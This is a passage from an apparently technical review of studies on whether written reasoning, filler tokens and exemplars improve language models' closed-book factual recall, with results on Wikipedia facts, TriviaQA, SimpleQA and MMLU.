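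Model size affected storage much more than recall. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version, while the share encoded but not known without reasoning rose to about 40%.

Rare facts and reversed questions gained the most from reasoning. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Its trained reasoning added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, reasoning added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on those in the original direction, cutting the gap from nine points to two. The models had no such trouble with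 reversed questions when they could choose from a list of answers.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the article's wording of a question and the everyday wording in any of 104 comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests.

The recovery rates count the facts that a model gained from reasoning but ignore those it lost. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that "known in either mode" therefore slightly overstates how well a model does with reasoning on. Some facts also sit close to the 50% threshold, so asking the same questions again without reasoning would "recover" a few of them by chance. The facts are also relatively easy because they come from Wikipedia, which nearly every developer trains on. Models have probably encoded a smaller share of the facts in other sources.

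### Reasoning from a prompt and reasoning from training

The values in the recovery column are lower when the reasoning comes from a prompt than when it comes from training. This is directly relevant to exemplars, which are also a kind of prompt. Calderon and colleagues investigated the difference by measuring how consistently each model got a fact right across its eight replies.

Written reasoning could raise pass@8 just by making a model's replies more varied. Better recall should raise reliability, meaning the model gets more questions right in nearly all of its replies.

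For the models with trained reasoning, reasoning raised both the number of questions they got right at least once and the number they got right almost every time. Variety alone can't explain the second gain.

When prompted to reason, Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently. GPT-4.1, also prompted to reason, improved modestly on both measures.

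The Gemma result shows that a reasoning prompt can improve pass@k and still make a single answer less dependable. It doesn't prove that only training can produce reliable gains, because the models differ in size, data and developer as well as in whether their reasoning comes from a prompt or from training. GPT-4.1 with a reasoning prompt also matched GPT-5.2, a later model trained to reason, at about 76%, counting facts known either with or without reasoning. GPT-4.1 had better direct recall and recovered less through reasoning.

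Yang, Zang and colleagues avoided most of these differences by changing only the prompt. In *Beyond Reasoning*, they tested three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) on single-fact questions, with no exemplars. One prompt asked for a single entity, as concisely as possible. The other told the model to think step by step, recall the relevant facts carefully and avoid answering prematurely. The reasoning prompt generally did better than a vote over 32 direct answers, but its gains were inconsistent across models and question sets.

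They also found a way of improving recall that involves no reasoning. They trained the same models with reinforcement learning to answer directly, rewarding right answers. Scores on Natural Questions, without the test questions that overlapped with the training set, rose sharply:

| Correct answers on Natural Questions (%) | Direct, before training | Direct, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 46.4 |
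| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4 | 34.1 |

Prompted reasoning fell far short of these gains. Before training, the right answers were often among the models' less likely replies. The trained models did about as well with one or two samples as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32, and at 256 samples the two performed almost equally well. So even small models store many more facts than they give in direct answers, and a step-by-step instruction brings out only some of the rest.

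### Suppressing a reasoning model's trace

Comparing a reasoning model with and without its reasoning is cleaner than comparing two different models. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt turned reasoning off by forcing the model to begin its reply with an empty reasoning section. They compared this with the model's default reasoning and with its reasoning after a "think step-by-step" cue. None of the prompts contained exemplars. The scores below use their looser method, which is based on extracted answers.

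| Correct answers (%) | Trace suppressed | Default reasoning | Reasoning with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Natural Questions | 24.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, Natural Questions | 23.1 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, TriviaQA | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Natural Questions | 6.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
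| GPT-5.2, TriviaQA | Not run | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, Natural Questions | Not run | 57.0 | 58.1 |

Suppressing the reasoning trace lowered scores by an average of 6.9 points across the three models where this was possible. The two larger models lost 14 or 15 points on TriviaQA and 5 or 6 on Natural Questions, while the smallest model's scores barely changed.

The average probably understates the effect, because the smallest model seems to have reasoned even without a trace. Ma and Hewitt also tested the models on competition mathematics, where GPT-OSS-20B fell from 80.9% to 25.9% without its trace, but R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 65.5% without a trace and 64.9% with one. A model that small is very unlikely to solve such problems without writing out the steps, so it most likely wrote them in the visible reply. Excluding this model raises the average loss to 9.9 points. The average could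 also overstate the effect, because these models learned to reason before every answer, and an empty reasoning section may be unfamiliar enough to make their direct answers worse.

The cue added only 0.8 points on average across the four models and two question sets. Ma and Hewitt found four of the eight gains statistically significant, including both for GPT-5.2. On mathematics, the cue slightly lowered the scores of the three open-weight models and raised GPT-5.2's score. They conclude that training on mathematics and coding has not taught these models to reason as well as they can when recalling facts.

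That conclusion is plausible, and their reinforcement learning results support it. Training GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA raised its score there from 60.1% to 70.0%, while the average trace grew only from 94 tokens to 107. In many cases the trained model reached the right answer sooner. Reasoning of this kind seems to be more a brief preparation for the answer than an argument for it. The next section covers experiments with meaningless filler and related facts that test what this preparation does.

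The gap between 6.9 and 0.8 is the useful result for someone writing exemplars, because it shows that most of the benefit on single-fact questions came from having a reasoning trace at all. A reasoning model already writes one, so a prompt can add little.

### When more reasoning stops helping

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, seem to contradict this. They tested 14 reasoning models closed-book on SimpleQA, on FACTS Parametric (questions that reflect real-world interests) and on FRAMES, a multi-hop set. They made each model reason for longer, either through its own settings or, for five open models, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. Most models gained little or no accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its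 accuracy hardly changed.

Wrong answers often became more common at higher reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". On SimpleQA, the share of all questions that GPT-OSS-20B answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points from low to high effort, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions the model had declined at low effort.

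Longer reasoning can lead a model to give more wrong answers without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 5% of the questions right, declines 80% and gets 15% wrong. If longer reasoning leads it to decline only 55%, and it still gets 5% right, it now gets 40% wrong.

A few models instead gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. Grok-3 mini did so mainly because it declined to answer more often. On SimpleQA, 93% of the wrong answers that disappeared became refusals, and the rest became right answers.

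These results mostly fit with the earlier ones because Ma and Hewitt compared no trace with a short one, while Zhao and colleagues compared a trace with a longer trace. Zhao and colleagues say that reasoning can still beat not reasoning, but that the gains from extra reasoning level off. GPT-OSS-20B, which appears in both papers, gained up to 15 points in Ma and Hewitt's study from its default reasoning, which averaged 94 tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini's shortest traces were about 300 tokens long, so the baseline already included any benefit from a short trace.

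The exceptions among the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, support this reading. They gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest budgets often cut these models off before they had finished.

The questions differ as well. Many in SimpleQA concern very obscure facts, which a model may never have stored. Zhao and colleagues put a mathematical limit on how far reasoning can help with those. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, where nothing in the question hints at the answer. If there are *m* equally likely answers and the trained model holds *I* bits of information about the right one, then however long it reasons,

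chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*

For a birthday, *m* is 365 and log₂ *m* is about 8.5. By this bound, a model with no information about the date is wrong at least 88% of the time. In practice it is wrong nearly always, since a random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the model has all 8.5 bits, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound allows a perfect score.

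So the bound limits only what a model can do about facts it hasn't stored. Zhao and colleagues draw the same distinction between questions where the model lacks the information and questions where it has the information but fails to use it. Encoding failures belong to the first group and recall failures to the second. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that had probably appeared in the models' training data, so their test has many recall failures that reasoning can fix. SimpleQA has fewer, at least for smaller models. In Yang, Zang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning added 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions, but all three models still scored between 3% and 5% on SimpleQA.

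This gives a rough way to predict what reasoning will add on single-fact questions:

gain ≈ share of facts stored but not recalled × recovery rate

Of the Wikipedia facts tested on Gemini 3 Pro, 25.8% were encoded but not directly recalled. Trained reasoning recovered 58% of these, a gain of about 15 points. At the 21% recovery rate that Gemma 3 27B showed under a reasoning prompt, the gain would be only about 5 points. If a model stores 30% of the facts in a set of obscure questions and already recalls 20%, the gain would be about 6 points at the higher rate and 2 at the lower one, before subtracting any facts that reasoning makes the model lose. A tester can estimate the share of facts that are encoded but not recalled by giving the model the source text up to the answer, as Calderon and colleagues did, for the questions it gets wrong.

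## How reasoning can bring up a single stored fact

GPT-OSS-20B recalled many more TriviaQA answers after writing a reasoning trace of about 94 tokens than after writing nothing, even though a trivia question has no steps to work through. Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations for gains like this. One is that writing any text gives the model more computation before it answers. The other is that the trace mentions related facts, which make the right answer easier to recall.

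They tested both on the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Flash, without exemplars. They also checked whether reasoning helped simply by breaking up the harder questions. About a tenth of SimpleQA Verified questions are labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. Reasoning did not help clearly more on these than on the rest in any of their three models. The group is small, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that reasoning mainly improved recall.

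### Extra computation

Each extra token between the question and the answer gives the model another pass through its layers, even if the token means nothing.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single answer was 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%.

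The model might do better with reasoning switched on only because it was trained more in that mode. To control for this, the team also tested a version in which the phrase appeared only once. Both versions use the same mode and neither has any content, so they differ only in length. The version that repeated the phrase did consistently better.

With reasoning off, the model wrongly answered that the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. With its normal trace, which restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run, it gave the right answer, 2018. It also answered 2018 with the repeated phrase, but not with the single phrase. This one case is weak evidence, since a model that gives some probability to both years will sometimes switch between them by chance.

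For a single answer, the meaningless text, a repeated phrase, recovered most of the benefit of normal reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues report that the model with normal reasoning correctly answered 27.9% of 975 SimpleQA Verified questions and 56.9% of 961 EntityQuestions. Depending on how it did on the questions they left out, its accuracy on the full sets was 27.2% to 29.7% for SimpleQA Verified and 54.7% to 58.6% for EntityQuestions. The repeated phrase therefore recovered at least 60% of the gain on the first set and at least 75% on the second.

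Normal reasoning had a clearer lead when the team sampled many answers. To summarise those results, they averaged the relative gain in pass@k over every *k* from 1 to 100, giving more weight to larger *k*:

Ω = Σ *k* × (pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / (pass@k without) ÷ Σ *k*

About half of the weight in Ω falls on values of *k* above 70, so Ω describes what a model can reach over many attempts and hardly reflects its accuracy on a single attempt. By this measure, filler on SimpleQA Verified helped more as it got longer, until the input reached 2,048 tokens. It helped less at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, and no length matched normal reasoning.

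### Why older tests of filler found no benefit

Earlier experiments with filler had mostly failed. Wei and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, which helped with neither school arithmetic nor sports questions. For arithmetic, they used as many dots as the problem's equation had characters, and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 6.5% with plain exemplars, 6.4% with dots and 14.3% with reasoning.

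Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice sets. They replaced its reasoning with strings of periods, from zero periods up to the length of its longest reasoning trace. The periods did not raise accuracy on any set. Accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, where real reasoning had added 4.4 and 2.7 points. It may have fallen because long runs of periods are unlike the model's training data.

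Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that these failures did not come from a basic limit of language models. They trained a 34-million-parameter model to decide whether any three entries in a list of numbers sum to zero. With dots before the answer, the model learned to do this perfectly. Without them, its accuracy stayed low even after five times as much training.

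The dots help because the work splits into independent parts. Each dot can add up one pair of entries, and a later layer can check whether a third entry cancels the sum. But the model learned to do this only when its training data included written solutions that worked through the pairs independently, not when each step in the solutions depended on the one before. Most reasoning in ordinary text has dependent steps, which may be why the older commercial models had not learned to use the dots.

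More recent models can benefit from filler text without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on easy competition mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately. Placing a count from 1 to 300 after the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and dots or meaningless Latin worked about as well. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from filler on generated arithmetic problems. The gains were larger in Greenblatt's later test on chains of facts, described in an earlier section.

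Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used questions that each need one fact and one sum, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The prompts contained filler, such as counting or alphabet sequences, which also appeared in their five exemplars. Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model without reinforcement learning for reasoning, from 54% to about 72%. Scrambling the sequences lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and placing filler before the question did not help.

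| Test | Model | Task | Without filler (%) | With filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | LaMDA 137B | School arithmetic | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Greenblatt | GPT-4 | Generated arithmetic | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition mathematics | 45 | 51 |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | One fact plus a sum | 54 | 72 |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | Sum of two facts | 27 | 36 |
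| Gekhman and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | EntityQuestions | 45.7 | 55.4 |

The older results were probably correct for the models of the time. Training models to reason can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had no such training. The task matters too. On Greenblatt's generated arithmetic problems, which take five to seven operations, DeepSeek V3 scored 16.7% without filler and 18.0% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

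Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the models computed during the filler. For sums of two facts, they could read the first fact from DeepSeek V3's internal state near the start of the filler, the second fact later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, its internal state usually still contained both facts but not the sum. To check that the model relied on this information, they paired one-fact questions that had the same number to add and copied the model's internal state during the filler from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time.

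On these questions, then, filler may have helped the model more with combining facts than with recalling them. The Gemini result is better evidence about recall because each question in EntityQuestions requires only one fact, such as who wrote a certain book.

Filler can also turn right answers into wrong ones. On 1,500 questions asking for the sum of two facts, counting as filler corrected 135 of DeepSeek V3's answers. Brauer and colleagues report a McNemar *p*-value of about 0.0005, which implies that counting also made a little over 80 right answers wrong.

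### Related facts

Since filler did not match normal reasoning, Gekhman and colleagues examined the traces. Few contained any step-by-step derivation. Most listed candidate answers, described a plan to search, or mentioned facts related to the question. They suspected that these facts help the model recall the answer, much as thinking of one concept makes it easier for people to recall related ones. They call this factual priming.

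To test it, they had to separate the facts from the rest of the trace without giving away the answer:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted every complete, self-contained factual statement from the trace.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed statements that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed statements that linked the correct answer to the question, then did the same for the answer that the model had originally given.

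Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered again with reasoning off and the remaining facts in its prompt. For the control, the team replaced the facts with "There is no factual information in the context." repeated to the same length. In a second pair of tests, the team kept reasoning on and replaced the trace with either the facts or "Let me think."

The facts clearly worked better than the dummy text in both modes, and better in the trace than in the prompt. On EntityQuestions, the short list of facts did as well as the full trace.

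In one example, the model had to name the tenth King of Nepal. With reasoning off, it incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king but left the first nine kings. Given those nine with reasoning off, the model named Birendra. Given dummy text of the same length, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, who was the seventh.

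The list probably helped in two ways. It turned the question into one about who came after the ninth king, which may be closer to how the fact appears in the training data. It also ruled out nine wrong answers, including the seventh king. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this elimination from that of priming.

The third filtering step kept mentions of the answer that didn't connect it to the question, so some lists still contained the right name. Gekhman and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The remaining facts helped less but still did much better than the dummy text, so some of the benefit must come from facts that don't contain the answer.

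Facts that a model writes after its answer can't help it recall that answer, so if reasoning works by priming, reasoning placed after the answer should not help. Wei and colleagues found this in an older experiment, but concluded from it that reasoning does more than activate relevant knowledge.

### Whether reasoning reaches answers that were out of reach

Reasoning might make the model's occasional answers more frequent, or it might produce answers the model would almost never give without it. Pass@k can help tell these two cases apart. The table shows the chance of a right answer on each sample and the resulting pass@k for two invented questions.

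| | Chance per sample (%) | pass@1 (%) | pass@100 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, before | 3 | 3 | 95 | 99.96 |
| Question A, after | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Question B, before | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 23 |
| Question B, after | 5 | 5 | 99 | 100 |

Reasoning greatly improves accuracy on question A when the model gets a single attempt, but the gap between answering with and without reasoning nearly disappears with enough samples, because the model could already produce the right answer without reasoning. On question B, the gap grows with more samples and is still wide at 256.

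Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Reasoning raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, throughout this range for every model on both question sets, and the gain often grew with *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of *k*. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that reasoning brings up answers that the models effectively cannot reach without it.

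The word "effectively" matters, since any answer with some probability will appear eventually. But Gekhman and colleagues used top-p sampling, which considers only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share. If the first token of the right answer falls outside that share, no number of samples will produce it. The share was 95% in both modes for the Gemini models. For Qwen3-32B, it was 95% with reasoning on and 80% with it off, as its developer recommends. The lower share may have excluded some correct answers when reasoning was off, so part of Qwen's large gain could come from the settings. The Gemini results don't have this problem because both modes used the same share.

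### Better recall without written reasoning

Yang, Zang and colleagues found a different pattern in the three small models from the previous section, which they trained with reinforcement learning to answer directly. The average relative gain across the three models and four question sets was about 27%, or about 36% without SimpleQA, where the training did not reliably help. In a further test on Qwen2.5 models, the gains persisted in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

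The trained models' lead over the originals had nearly disappeared by 256 samples, which resembles question A. The training mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce.

To see which questions benefited, the team sampled 128 answers to each test question before training, then looked at the questions the model had got wrong with greedy decoding. When the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 samples, the trained model got the question right about 52% of the time. When it had never appeared, the trained model still got 6% to 13% right, although the training data contained none of these facts.

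A model may still be able to produce a right answer that never appears in 128 samples. An answer with a 2.3% chance per sample would be missing from all 128 about one time in twenty. Yang, Zang and colleagues found that questions whose right answer never appeared were also the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, and training on them alone achieved about 83% of the full gain. The models occasionally produced a right answer during training, and the reward made it more common.

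In Ma and Hewitt's work, reinforcement learning on written reasoning added 9.9 points on TriviaQA for GPT-OSS-20B. Training direct answers gave similar gains of 6 to 11 points for the three smaller models. The models and scoring differ, so this comparison is rough, but better recall doesn't require a reasoning trace.

The two pass@k results are less contradictory than they look. Gekhman and colleagues stopped at 100 samples, and the gap Yang, Zang and colleagues measured was still there at 64. The two teams also used different models and mostly different questions. Yang, Zang and colleagues sampled from all possible tokens, so no answer was excluded in advance. Settling the matter would require comparing trained reasoning, direct answers and trained direct recall using one model and one set of questions, up to the same number of samples.

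### What this means for writing prompts

Neither study tested exemplars, and a prompt can't change a model's weights the way reinforcement learning does. The results suggest what to try in a prompt, but not how much it will help.

If reasoning reaches answers that direct sampling rarely finds, drawing more samples of direct answers won't replace it. The priming result suggests that exemplars should show the model writing specific related facts, such as the kings in order, rather than general remarks about thinking carefully.

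The reinforcement learning results suggest that for many questions a model answers wrongly when asked directly, it also gives the right answer, but less often. Exemplars might make some of these right answers more frequent. Like the training, they would most likely succeed where the right answer is already fairly common. A tester can sample a few dozen direct answers to each question the model got wrong and count how often the right one appears. If it almost never does, the model may not have stored the fact, and exemplars probably won't help much.

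Testers can also check whether a gain comes from the facts in the reasoning or just from the extra text by replacing the reasoning in the exemplars with dots or counting of about the same length. If the model scores as well as it does with the reasoning exemplars, the content of the reasoning isn't helping. If it scores no better than with plain exemplars, the content is probably what matters. Models can follow such exemplars. Given a few of them and an instruction not to reason in words, the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts in tests by Brauer and colleagues. On those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

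## Multiple-choice tests of knowledge

The gains from reasoning in the last two sections came on questions where the model had to produce the answer itself. Much of the best-known evidence that chain of thought does little for knowledge comes from tests that list the possible answers. The most familiar is MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from history to mathematics. Its prompts include no passage, so the questions are closed-book, but the options still give the model information it can use, which changes what reasoning can do.

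### What the options give away

One science question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. A model that would not have come up with a car engine by itself may still recognise that it burns fuel. Even if it doesn't, it can rule out the refrigerator and the bottle, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. Elimination takes one step per option, so a model can use written reasoning even when the question depends on a single fact.

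Models can also often choose the correct answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, the school science set. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the car engine question this way by picking the one item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the experimenters replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini no longer found the answer.

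Most of the strategies were less shallow than that. Common strategies in 180 traces from three models included recalling facts about each option, discarding false statements and guessing the missing question. When a model guessed a question, its guess matched the real ARC question in meaning 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly.

Blind guessing also raises scores, as it does on yes/no questions, and the same correction extends to *k* options. A model that answers a share *p* of questions correctly without options should score

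*p* + (1 − *p*) / *k*

which is 62.5% for a model that gets half right unaided and then sees four options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on the same questions with and without options. Every model above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when it saw the options before reasoning, and nearly every model beat the guessing formula. The questions included mathematics and code, and a program rather than a model graded the free answers, so some of the gap is probably correct answers that the program failed to match.

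### Early results on MMLU and medical exams

In 2022 and 2023, models often scored no better on multiple-choice knowledge tests with chain-of-thought prompts than with direct prompts. *UL2* (2022), a paper about a Google language model, compares the two kinds of prompt on MMLU for the instruction-tuned Flan models. The table also includes two medical comparisons, described below.

| Model and test | Direct (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Difference |
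|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B, MMLU | 73.5 | 70.9 | −2.6 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B, MMLU | 59.6 | 56.9 | −2.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL 11B, MMLU | 55.1 | 48.6 | −6.5 |
| InstructGPT, US licensing exam | 46.0 | 46.1 | +0.1 |
| InstructGPT, MedMCQA | 44.0 | 40.4 | −3.6 |

Medical licensing questions look better suited to reasoning, because they typically describe a patient at length. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, tested InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) without exemplars, using five wordings of the step-by-step instruction. On US licensing questions, which average 117 words, these prompts did as well on average as a direct prompt. They did worse on MedMCQA, whose medical entrance exam questions average 13 words and so rely more on recall.

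Small changes in the prompt's wording could change the answer. One question describes a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia and asks which of four factors most strongly suggests a poor outlook. Under one wording, the model worked through the options in order and correctly chose his chromosome abnormality, but under two others it chose his age. A medical expert who read 50 of the model's reasoning traces found that 47% of those ending in a wrong answer never narrowed the choice to one option. The model still gave a letter in these cases, and Liévin and colleagues suspect that it defaults to A or D.

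With five reasoning exemplars and a vote over 100 sampled traces, code-davinci-002 scored 60.2% on the medical licensing questions, just above the pass mark of 60%. Much of this result came from the vote, since Liévin and colleagues found that a single chain-of-thought reply was not competitive with direct prompting. The score is therefore weaker evidence for reasoning exemplars than it seems.

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) is hard to use for the same reason. Its researchers wrote exemplars with a panel of clinicians, and Flan-PaLM reached 67.6% on the licensing questions with several prompting methods combined, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of chain of thought. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) gives a cleaner comparison for Med-PaLM 2, a later medical model. On MMLU's 265 clinical knowledge questions,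 the model scored 88.3% (234 correct) both with five plain exemplars and with chain of thought and voting.

### *To CoT or not to CoT?*

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied the question on a much larger scale in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, first by surveying published results. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct prompts on the same model and dataset, with 1,218 comparisons in total. They excluded results that used voting, external tools or models fine-tuned for chain of thought. When a paper tried several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct prompt.

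Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8. That 0.7-point gain is weak evidence about parametric knowledge, though, because the survey's category for encyclopedic knowledge consists mostly of open-book tests, and its definitions put closed-book question answering in the same category as reading comprehension.

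The second part of the study is more relevant. Sprague and colleagues ran 14 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 20 datasets. These are the average scores with no exemplars:

| Type of task | Direct (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (for example, murder mysteries) | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
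| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

The knowledge row covers four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options), and the two parts of ARC.

MMLU includes a good deal of mathematics. Sprague and colleagues separated it out by checking whether the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign, which they found worked as well as a trained classifier. About 10% of MMLU questions met this test. Averaged over the 14 models, they accounted for 2.1 of the 3.6 points that chain of thought gained. Chain of thought added about 21 points on these questions and about 1.7 on the others. On MMLU-Pro, 42% of questions met the test, and they accounted for almost nine-tenths of an 11.7-point gain.

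The paper attributes "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU to questions with an equals sign, though people often quote the figure as simply 95%. The share varies widely between models: it was 94% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which gained 5.4 points from questions with no equals sign.

MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, so the average model's 1.7-point gain from chain-of-thought on the non-mathematical ones comes to roughly 200 extra right answers. For a model scoring about 72% on those questions, this gain would be statistically significant (McNemar's test, *p* near 0.01) even if the model never missed the same question under both prompts. The gain is real for many of these models, but it is small relative to the amount of extra text they had to write.

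### With exemplars and without

Sprague and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts, with five exemplars each, and concluded that exemplars largely don't change which tasks benefit from chain of thought. Their published scores allow the four-prompt comparison from earlier in the report, averaged here over the ten models they ran with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

| | Direct (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain |
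|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no exemplars | 68.6 | 71.9 | +3.3 |
| MMLU, exemplars | 70.8 | 73.3 | +2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, no exemplars | 39.8 | 49.3 | +9.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, exemplars | 41.2 | 50.0 | +8.8 |

Exemplars raised all the scores a little, but they raised the direct scores slightly more, so the advantage of chain-of-thought over direct answering shrank by about 0.8 points on MMLU and 0.7 on MMLU-Pro. These models did not particularly need worked reasoning in the prompt, because a one-line instruction already gave nearly all of the benefit. PaLM, a base model, had needed exemplars on HotpotQA largely to learn the answer format, and an instruction-tuned model choosing a letter needs far less help with that.

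### Newer models

Reasoning has become more useful relative to answering directly as models have improved. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) tested six models in early 2023 on 198 multiple-choice questions, a third of them medical, with no exemplars. It scored agreement with the right answers on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.71 with a plain prompt and 0.80 with "Let's think step by step", while Flan-T5 scored 0.49 and 0.46. With so few questions, the margins of error overlap in both cases.

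Balepur and colleagues tested a later generation of models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and a graduate-level set called Super GPQA. They used a model's trained reasoning if it had any and otherwise instructed it to think step by step, again with no exemplars. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 pairings of model and test when the models were given the full question, and in 15 when they were given only the options.

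On Super GPQA, some models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-5 Mini, did nearly as well when given only the options as when given the whole question. Reasoning widened the gap between the two scores, so it was helping those models use the question and not only clues in the options. Some of the improvement must come from mathematics questions, but Balepur and colleagues don't report those separately, as Sprague and colleagues did. The direction of change since 2022 is clear, but it is unclear how much reasoning helps on questions of pure knowledge.

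### Does a flat MMLU score mean no gain in closed-book answering?

A reader of *To CoT or not to CoT?* might reasonably conclude that chain of thought is a waste of tokens for any factual question. This argument is stronger than the previous two sections on recall may suggest. MMLU's non-mathematical questions draw on parametric knowledge, with no passage to help the model. Grading a letter avoids most of the problems with exact-match grading, so a small gain is less likely to be an artefact. The result also holds across 14 models from several developers, whereas many of the closed-book comparisons with exemplars used one model and one set of exemplars.

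The trouble is that the options do part of the job that reasoning would otherwise do. Suppose that a model stores 80% of the facts in a test but can produce only 50% when asked directly, and that reasoning raises this to 62%. On open questions, the gain is 12 points. Now list four options, and suppose that the model recognises 95% of the facts it stores, even without reasoning. Its direct score is

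0.80 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.82

and if reasoning made its recognition perfect, it would score 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85. A 12-point gain in recall would show up as 3 points at most. The numbers are invented, but the squeeze happens whenever a model recognises much more than it can produce.

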